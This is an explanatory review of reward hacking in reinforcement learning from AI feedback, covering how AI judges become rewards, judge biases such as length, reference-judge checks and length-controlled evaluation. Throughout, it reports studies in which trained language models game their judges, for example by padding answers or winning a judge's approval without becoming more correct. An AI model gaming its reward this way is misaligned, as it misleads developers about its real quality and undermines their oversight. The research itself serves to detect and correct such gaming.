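# Gaming of AI judges in RLAIF and constitutional training

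## How an AI judge's preferences become a training reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a method of training language models in which one language model evaluates another's answers and the evaluations steer the training. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human annotators mark the better of two answers. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers now use models for much of that work. However, the evaluating model makes systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers over short ones of equal merit, and training rewards answers that exploit those mistakes. The model in training can then get higher and higher scores while its answers stay the same or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking, or gaming.

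The policy is the language model being trained. The reward is a number attached to each of its answers. The judge is a language model whose verdicts on those answers determine the reward, either directly or through a preference model, which learns from pairwise comparisons to score individual answers. Constitutional training is the form of RLAIF in which the judge compares answers using a written list of principles, called the constitution. Gaming means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of improving the answer.

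### One step of reinforcement learning

The policy writes several answers to each prompt, eight or sixteen in recent experiments, which differ because it picks each word partly by chance. The judge scores every answer, and the training algorithm has no other information about the answers' quality. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make the better-scored answers more probable and the worse-scored ones less so. A training run repeats this on new batches of prompts for several hundred steps, sometimes more than a thousand.

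*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), like most recent work on AI judges, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO takes the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so an answer earns credit only if it scores above the group's average. Many set-ups also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the model it started from, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved.

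### Three routes from judge to reward

The oldest method uses the judge's preferences to train a preference model, which then supplies the reward. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic aimed to train a harmless assistant using 16 written principles instead of human labels of harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and trained a model on the rewrites. That model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. The judge, a separate language model, received the conversation, one principle drawn at random, and the two answers as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues used the probabilities the judge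 assigned to A and B as the label, so 0.9 against 0.1 recorded a clearer preference than 0.55 against 0.45. They trained a preference model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning with the preference model, rather than the judge, scoring every answer.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, tested how much quality is lost by training on AI labels instead of human ones. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the AI-feedback policy to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback policy. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Results like these explain why the method spread despite its weaknesses.

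The same paper introduced a method that skips the preference model and has the judge score answers directly during reinforcement learning. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues use the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, rather than the single number it would write. A judge that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 therefore gives 7.5. In summarization, with a small judge in both cases, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the one trained through a preference model in 60% of comparisons. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use the same weighted average on a scale from 0 to 9. The drawback is the computing required, because the judge has to process every answer at every step. When Liu and colleagues used judges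 that write out their reasoning before they score, running the judge took as many machines as training the policy.

In the newest of the three routes, the judge marks an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a person or model has usually written for one prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. For the question about the knee, an invented rubric might give 5 points for naming the likely causes, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 7 out of 10, or 0.7. Criteria can also carry negative weight, in which case the answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, showed that this could serve as a reward in medicine and science,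 where few questions have a simple answer key. Its best variant improved on direct judge scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of health questions with physician-written rubrics. Rubrics also helped smaller judges, which are more affordable, to reward the right things.

### Where error enters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, describes RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. It remains an open question how closely the two agree and how their disagreement, which has more than one source, affects models trained on the AI's preferences.

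Some of the bias in an AI judge's preferences comes from the wording of the principle it applies. Bai and colleagues found that policies trained for too long against their preference model became overly harsh or fell back on stock reassurance. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples. They also found that drawing one of 16 principles at random for each label gave more robust preference-model scores than using a single principle. This is probably because the quirks of any one phrasing then affect only a fraction of the labels.

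A judge can also apply a well-worded principle badly. Lee and colleagues observed that the order of the two answers affects the judge's choice, especially in small models, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Bai and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made large judges more accurate on test comparisons, but it also pushed the label probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better, which suggests that the judge's confidence had introduced errors into the reward.

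Rubric marking makes these mistakes easier to count. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges' verdicts on each criterion with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, credited criteria that the majority rejected in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical prompts and 19.8% on science prompts. The rates for the larger GPT-OSS-120B were 4.8% and 5.5%. Both judges less often made the opposite mistake of denying credit that the majority would have given. False credit is the more serious error in training, because it rewards the policy for something the answer lacks for as long as the judge keeps making the same mistake.

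When a preference model is trained on the judge's verdicts, it adds errors of its own. It learns from a limited number of comparisons between answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its answers resemble those early ones less, and the preference model has to extrapolate. Lee and colleagues call such a model "stale" and propose direct scoring as the remedy. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward in RLAIF compresses another model's approximation of human values, so the reward also misses whatever the judge overlooks. Direct scoring removes the preference model's errors, but the reward still depends on how the instructions are worded and how the judge applies them.

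In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimated how far a model can usefully be optimized against a preference model trained on a given number of comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for true preferences, had it label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and fitted much smaller preference models to the labels. The gain in true reward from optimizing against the small models grew roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence from the starting model, whichever was smaller. At that rate, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would only about double the divergence up to which optimization is useful, and going further risks making the answers worse. The experiments selected the best of many samples or reweighted the policy's outputs,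 so the exact figures may not carry over to a full reinforcement-learning run.

### The parts of a judge's score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is the score the developers would give if they could measure what they care about. Bias is whatever consistently raises or lowers the judge's score for reasons other than quality, such as length or tone. Noise is the remaining random variation.

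An invented example shows what bias does to training. Suppose that a judge adds 0.5 points for every 100 words, and leave noise aside.

| Answer | True quality | Length | Bias | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 200 words | +1.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 6.8 | 300 words | +1.5 | 8.3 |

Training favours B, although A is the better answer. If the two answers are the only ones in a GRPO group, their mean score is 8.15 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so A receives −1 and B receives +1. They would receive the same values if B had won by only a hundredth of a point. Scoring by true quality would have given A the +1 and B the −1.

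A judge's errors distort training most when they consistently favour one kind of answer. A length bonus favours longer answers on every prompt, so its effect accumulates. Random errors favour the wrong answer on some prompts and the right one on others, so most of their effect cancels over many prompts. If a judge scored every answer two points too high, the GRPO update would not change, because the algorithm subtracts the mean score.

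A policy can still improve under a biased judge. An answer of 200 words with a quality of 7.5 would score 8.5 and beat both A and B. Under this judge, adding 100 words raises the score whenever it lowers quality by less than half a point, but a quality gain larger than the available length bonus still wins. This may be why training against a flawed judge often goes well at first. Early on, the policy can make many real improvements, and after it has made the easy ones, it can still raise its score by writing longer answers.

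Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as training that raises the average bias term in the reward while average true quality stays level or falls. To track both, they build a known bias into the reward. One judge gives a rubric score, which stands in for true quality, and a second judge adds a fixed bonus whenever an answer shows a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. The researchers train the policy on the total and log the two parts separately.

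### Recognising gaming

Outside an experiment of that kind nobody can observe the parts separately. The training reward cannot settle the question by itself, since it rises when answers improve and also when the policy gets better at triggering the judge's mistakes. Researchers therefore take a second measurement that never enters the reward. The usual one comes from a reference judge, a separate and generally stronger model that grades the same answers at intervals. (Many papers call the training judge the "proxy" and the reference judge the "gold" judge.)

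Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes the general problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large preference model in place of human annotators and trained a smaller model on its labels. As they optimized against the smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

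The same curve appears with current judges. Yang and colleagues trained a policy with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics and, every 20 steps, had two judges grade its answers to health questions outside the training set. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much per word, so it served only as a check. Both scores rose until about step 240. The reference score then began to fall from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

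The important result is that one judge's curve falls while the other's rises. A difference in strictness could explain a wide gap between the judges, but a fixed difference would only shift a whole curve up or down by a constant, so it could not make the curves move in opposite directions. This argument assumes that the reference judge's own errors stay roughly constant as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot establish this, so they also examined which criteria the training judge over-credited and how the policy's writing had changed.

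A reference judge is still a language model. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three, from different developers, and call it a stronger reference but not ground truth. Its members' agreement with human graders was about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, which is within the range of agreement among human graders. A stronger judge can also share the training judge's weaknesses. In some runs by Liu and colleagues, the reference score rose along with the training reward because the policy had found a kind of answer that misled both judges, and only reading the answers revealed this.

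Questions with checkable answers allow a firmer test. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems. The model wrote candidate answers, judged them without an answer key, and learned to favour the ones it had accepted. Zhou also checked the answers against the correct ones, but kept the results out of both judging and training. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20.

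Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from working through the problems step by step. When the model could reason normally, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly 0.1, as expected, because a policy that is mostly right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. The size of the effect therefore depends on the task and the model, and a pass rate of 0.94 against an accuracy of 0.20 should not be treated as typical. The growth of the gap seems to come from rewarding the judge's approval. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the correct answer and changed nothing else, the gap did not grow and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

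## Growing response length

Most gaming can be detected only by checking the training judge's scores against a reference judge or an answer key. Length is easier to track because it only requires counting words, and researchers have measured it more thoroughly than any other form of gaming. A longer answer may also be a better one, so a rising word count does not prove gaming. Most research on length tries to separate gaming from real improvement.

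### Length in early preference models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback made answers longer from the start, which researchers largely dismissed as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length, using three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on a technical forum decided which answer counted as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the worse one came from instructions such as a request for unhelpful output. They trained a preference model on each set, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

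They sorted answers from before and after training into bands of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and compared the preference model's scores within each band, where any improvement unrelated to length would appear. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers probably had little room to grow because they were already close to the maximum length before training. The WebGPT and Stack figures are less reliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. In second runs, with a stronger KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, the share was 15% on WebGPT and 57% on Stack.

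Another experiment removed the preference model altogether and made the reward depend on length alone:

reward = 1 − | length ÷ target − 1 |

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer earns 1 and a 78-token answer earns 0.5, regardless of content. Singhal and colleagues compared the resulting policies with the policy before reinforcement learning, using twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

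| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training on the preference model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Win rate, trained on the preference model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward matched the preference models to within two percentage points. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated annotators may simply favour long answers, but the last row of the table suggests that this is not the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy was on average longer than the length-trained policy's answers, yet it won only about half the time. Length training must therefore have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty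 discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing more. Without the penalty, RLCD answers averaged 163 tokens instead of 98, and the win rate was 51% instead of 64%. The experiment shows that tens of thousands of comparisons taught the policy little that a token count could not have taught it, but it does not show that reinforcement learning taught only length.

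The preference models favored longer answers much more strongly than their training data did. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the preference model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the preference models learned almost nothing from most pairs. When they made confident predictions, they mostly chose the longer answer, even when the label favored the shorter one. Balancing the lengths in the RLCD data only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. A preference model trained on an AI judge's labels could magnify a slight preference for length in the same way.

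### A policy that judges its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the policy itself as the training judge. They made the first iteration of the policy by training Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.

A separate, fixed model then wrote new prompts, and the policy wrote four answers to each. The policy also graded each answer three times from 0 to 5, and the average became the answer's score. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair, unless their scores were equal. Yuan and colleagues trained the policy on 3,964 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one without a separate preference model. This produced the second iteration, which wrote and graded the answers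 used to train the third.

The grading instructions award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers grew longer even though the top mark requires an answer "without extraneous information".

| Iteration | Average answer length | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,092 | 9.9% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 1,552 | 15.4% | 59.3% |
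| 3 | 2,552 | 20.4% | 57.7% |

By the third iteration, the answers were 2.3 times as long as in the first, though Yuan and colleagues give no unit for the lengths. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, doubled over the same period. Accuracy on school mathematics slipped, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 69%. Yuan and colleagues had expected little change on such tests because their training prompts were largely unrelated to them. Still, the lack of improvement fits their conclusion that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

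Yuan and colleagues note that the growth in length "may be a factor in relative performance". They call for more study of the known link between length and estimated quality, and of whether reward hacking can occur in their set-up, which used language models both for the training reward and for some of the final evaluation. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 instructions, three annotators from the research team also favoured the later iterations by growing margins. This makes it less likely that the gain existed only in GPT-4's judgments. But the gain could still partly reflect length, because people also tend to favour longer answers and the comparison did not adjust for length, as length-controlled win rates try to do.

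### Whether current judges prefer longer answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that answer length had a much smaller effect on newer judges' verdicts than papers from 2023 had reported. It tested 21 judges, including frontier models available in April 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of answers that human experts had compared. For each judge, the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was at most 0.011, where 0 means no relationship. The study used only one set of grading instructions.

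*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a large length effect with even newer judges. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. In simulated consultations with patients, the improvement ranged from 1.66 to 3.00 places. These estimates compare answers to the same question under the same judge, and control for the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. The judges also scored five criteria, including completeness, verifiability and source quality, and extra text can easily improve an answer on all three. Ansari and colleagues cannot tell whether the judges rewarded added detail, unnecessary words or both.

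An experiment can remove the ambiguity by adding words without adding information. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. He scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so +1 means the judge always chose the padded answer. Norman and colleagues also tested all five of his judges.

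| Judge | Preference for the padded answer | Correlation of length and verdict on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

With 50 pairs, a score of −0.12 means that the judge chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, so Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter answers may be chance. The positive scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to attribute to chance, but the same judges show almost no length effect on MT-Bench. This is probably because MT-Bench answers come from different models and often differ plainly in quality, which then decides the verdict. Length can affect the verdict when two answers are about equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of judges that listen to spoken answers, supports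 this explanation. Every judge favoured the longer of two answers that people had rated equal, but such pairs made up only about a fifth of the data, and GPT-4o-Audio's overall ranking still correlated with the human one at above 0.9.

Comparisons between answers of similar quality matter most for training. GRPO compares answers that one policy has written to the same prompt, and these tend to be similar in quality. A judge that ranks different models correctly can therefore still reward length when it compares these answers.

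The newest judges may have begun to penalise padding, even when told to ignore length. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded answers to 500 questions in mathematics and science and told every judge to ignore length. They called a judge biased if padding changed at least 5 more verdicts in 100 than resending the same prompt did. Padding the worse answer biased none of five judges from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it did bias one of two judges from 2024. Padding the better answer biased all five newer judges and neither of the older ones. It is debatable whether penalising the padding was an error, because both answers to each question reached the correct result and the better one was better only because it was clearer, so padding may have removed its one advantage.

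Judges of images and speech have changed less. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that take both images and text were more easily swayed by a wordier version of the same answer than by the order of the answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, AI judges favoured longer answers by 17.3 percentage points, and people favoured them by 12.9.

On this evidence, the strongest text judges no longer reward pure filler, at least when their instructions rule it out. But a policy can also lengthen an answer with caveats, background and further suggestions that look useful, and the medical results suggest that current judges still score these longer answers higher.

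### Why training finds length early

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already does some of the time, and answers to the same prompt always differ in length. In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the untrained policy averaged 59 tokens on RLCD, while the longest of eight answers averaged 117. Each group of answers therefore includes long and short ones from the first training step. But if the policy rarely produces a particular fact or valid argument, all eight answers may lack it, and the judge then cannot reward it.

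Extra length also affects many criteria at once. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers grew over training from 2,086 to 5,778 characters in one setting and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench. They distinguish criteria that an answer meets by including something from criteria that it meets by leaving something out. Across 500 prompts at eight points in training, longer answers met more of the first kind, while length had essentially no relationship with the second. When a rubric consists mostly of the first kind, each added paragraph can earn points and seldom loses any. Mahmoud and colleagues present the relationship between length and criteria met as a correlation and do not claim that the rubrics caused the growth.

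In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that squeezing many human preferences into one score tends to preserve traits that are easy to detect, such as length and formatting. They say the policy has to change less to produce these traits than to reason better, so training shifts it towards them first.

Longer answers are also sometimes better, which may be the main reason growth in length is hard to prevent. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and his judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of needless length, cites earlier work which found that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. If a policy starts with answers that are too short, early growth is an improvement and the judge is right to reward it. But if the judge cannot detect when added text stops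 helping, it keeps rewarding growth, and the same update continues to make answers longer.

Answers can also grow longer for reasons other than the judge. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites evidence that GRPO itself lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) studied training in which a program instead of a judge checks the answers, and length grew with one mix of training questions but collapsed with another. A length curve from a single run therefore cannot show that the judge is responsible. Comparing rewards is more informative. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO with a reward for the outcome, but grew without limit under a rubric reward that lacked a length penalty.

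### Telling elaboration from padding

Verbosity labels do not show whether a long answer is padded. Under the annotation guide of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons, annotators judge length against what the prompt calls for, so a bare "yes" is succinct as a reply to a yes-or-no question. But they also label an answer verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from rich detail. Padding is text that a reader could lose without missing anything, so finding it requires testing what the extra words contribute.

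Soumik's two sets of pairs come close to such a test. A judge that responds only to length scores both the padded answer and the complete answer above the shorter ones, while a judge that responds to content scores the complete answer higher and gives padding no credit or marks it down. The same design would work on a trained policy's own answers. Editors could cut each answer to what the question needs, and experts could check whether the cuts removed anything of value. If the training judge's score falls and the experts find no loss, the policy has been earning reward for padding.

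Added text can also be wrong, so a fair test has to check its accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that longer answers contain more claims, each of which may be false. According to work cited in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, judges based on GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were incorrect. Ordinary test data can hide this weakness because the more informative answer is usually right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) therefore varied the share of pairs in which the more informative answer was wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when such pairs made up 32% of the data, but only slightly more often than guessing when the share was half. The same paper measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better.

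Few training studies have run such tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers to legal and financial questions grew longer under every training judge it tried, but does not establish whether the growth was useful elaboration or reward exploitation. For the medical rankings, Ansari and colleagues have begun but not completed a blinded physician review, which could show whether clinicians also place the longer answers higher.

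## Comparing models with response length held equal

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, the win rate rose as the answers grew longer, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better answers. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's.

The RLAIF study by Lee and colleagues contains an early estimate of this kind, based on the choices of human evaluators. Reinforcement learning had lengthened the summaries from an average of 132 characters to 164 with AI feedback and 161 with human feedback. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability that evaluators would prefer one summary over another, given the ratio of their lengths, and then calculated that probability for summaries of equal length. The AI-feedback policy's win rate over the baseline fell from 71%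 to 59%, and the human-feedback policy's from 73% to 61%. Both policies still beat the baseline and stayed two points apart, but each lost more than half of its lead over 50%. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it relies on the regression having learned the true relationship between length and preference. They suggest that training all the policies to write summaries of similar length would be more principled.

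### The regression in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, explain each of the judge's preferences as the sum of three terms:

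P(model's answer wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and positive numbers become probabilities above 50%.

The model term is the general difference in ability between the model and the baseline, and it is the same for every instruction. The instruction term allows for the baseline being stronger on some tasks, such as coding, than on others. The length term is

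φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of that difference)

The difference is positive when the model's answer is longer than the baseline's. Tanh rises steeply near zero and then flattens out as it approaches 1, so each further increase in length adds less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preferences for this model. The regression estimates φ by comparing instructions on which the model wrote relatively long answers with those on which it wrote relatively short ones.

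Dubois and colleagues estimate each instruction's difficulty once, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the older scores. To get the controlled win rate, they set the difference in length to zero, which removes the length term, and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions. Like an ordinary win rate, the result is 50% when a baseline is compared with itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%.

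Suppose, for example, that φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and a typical answer differs in length from the baseline's by one standard deviation.

| Invented model | Model term | Length term | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in quality, longer answers | 0 | tanh(1) = +0.76 | 68% | 50% |
| Better, shorter answers | +0.4 | tanh(−1) = −0.76 | 41% | 60% |

The first model wins 68% of comparisons only because its answers are longer. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, its raw win rate would rise only to 72%, and with this coefficient extra length could never raise it above about 73%. The second model is better but loses most of its comparisons.

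The real leaderboard changed in similar ways. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A version of the open model Mistral tuned with DPO averaged 2,616 characters and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, losing eight places. Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

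### Evidence that the correction works

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation was 0.94 before the length correction and 0.98 after it. The evidence for a real increase is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that the AI judge had rewarded length more than the voters did. It cannot show that the correction removed all the influence of length, because Arena voters also tend to favour longer answers.

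In another test, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. If the correction worked perfectly and the instruction changed only length, the controlled win rate would stay the same.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
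| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of the difference for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across prompts, relative to the average win rate, fell from 25% to 10%. For the other two models, the gap between detailed and concise answers narrowed only slightly in percentage points, from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1 and from 14 to 12 for GPT-4. Part of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

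The correction also created a new way to inflate a score. If a model's bad answers are very short, the regression can attribute the losses to their brevity and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues altered GPT-4's answers in this way, its raw win rate was 3.7% but its length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The penalty reduced the inflated score to 12.2% and barely affected the scores of ordinary models.

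### Comparing only answers of similar length

Researchers can avoid the regression by keeping only pairs of answers that are about equally long. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) did this in *reWordBench*. They had trained a preference model to give paraphrases of an answer similar scores, and a Llama 3 70B judge preferred the answers this model selected to those selected by an ordinary preference model. To rule out length as the explanation, they kept only pairs that differed in length by no more than three tokens and discarded identical answers. The win rates for the paraphrase-trained model in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52%.

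This check needs no assumption about how length affects the judge, but it discards most of the data, leaving 100 to 250 pairs from about 3,000 prompts in each setting. The standard error is therefore about three to five percentage points, so 52% is compatible with no difference. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative, since two answers are more likely to fall within three tokens of each other when both are short.

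A less wasteful method calculates separate win rates for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and prompts where it is shorter, then averages the two. Dubois and colleagues found that this raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena only to 0.95. The average is also unstable when one group is small, and the altered GPT-4 answers gained 40.8 points under this method, compared with 8.5 under the regression. *SERL* (2025) matches lengths during training instead of evaluation. The policy judges pairs of its own answers, and only pairs with similar lengths count towards the reward.

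### Setting a length limit in the prompt

Many prompts leave the right length open. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. Its benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, adds a word limit to 802 of the AlpacaEval instructions. The limit is the length of the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave to the original instruction, and that answer also serves as the baseline. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge, whose prompt omits the limit, compares it with the baseline.

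Under these rules a policy gains nothing by writing past the limit, but the judge can still favour an answer that uses all the available words over a shorter one. The score also mixes the quality of an answer with the model's ability to follow a length instruction. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. On ordinary AlpacaEval with length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate was 55.0% and Llama 3 70B's was 34.4%. A ranking based on length instructions therefore measures how well models answer within a limit, which matters most to people who intend to set one.

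### Style control on public leaderboards

A leaderboard based on public votes cannot set the length of answers, because its users write the prompts. Such leaderboards usually rate models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and converts the difference between two strengths into a probability of winning. Style control adds a term for differences in presentation:

P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in style)

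The regression represents style as several measurable features, each with its own coefficient γ. A model's rating is its estimated strength after the regression attributes part of each result to style. All models share the same coefficients, whereas Length-Controlled AlpacaEval estimates φ separately for each model.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applies this method to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of Chatbot Arena prompts in which an AI judge scores the answers. It controls for answer length and the density of headers, bold text and lists, of which length had the largest influence. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been the default view on Chatbot Arena's successor, Arena.ai, since May 2025. *RSI Arena* uses similar features but re-estimates the coefficients from its own votes at each stage, and it publishes ratings with and without the control. It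 excludes answers based on web searches because search results and citations give them a different style from ordinary chat answers.

The control can change which models appear strongest. *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on conversations about images, found that InternVL and Reka Flash dropped sharply in the rankings when style was controlled for, and that style heavily affected votes on image captioning. It also tested a control for specificity, measured by the number of named entities in an answer. Calling a feature "style" involves a judgment about quality. A caption that names more of the people and places in a picture may be a better caption, and a control for specificity would remove the credit for that.

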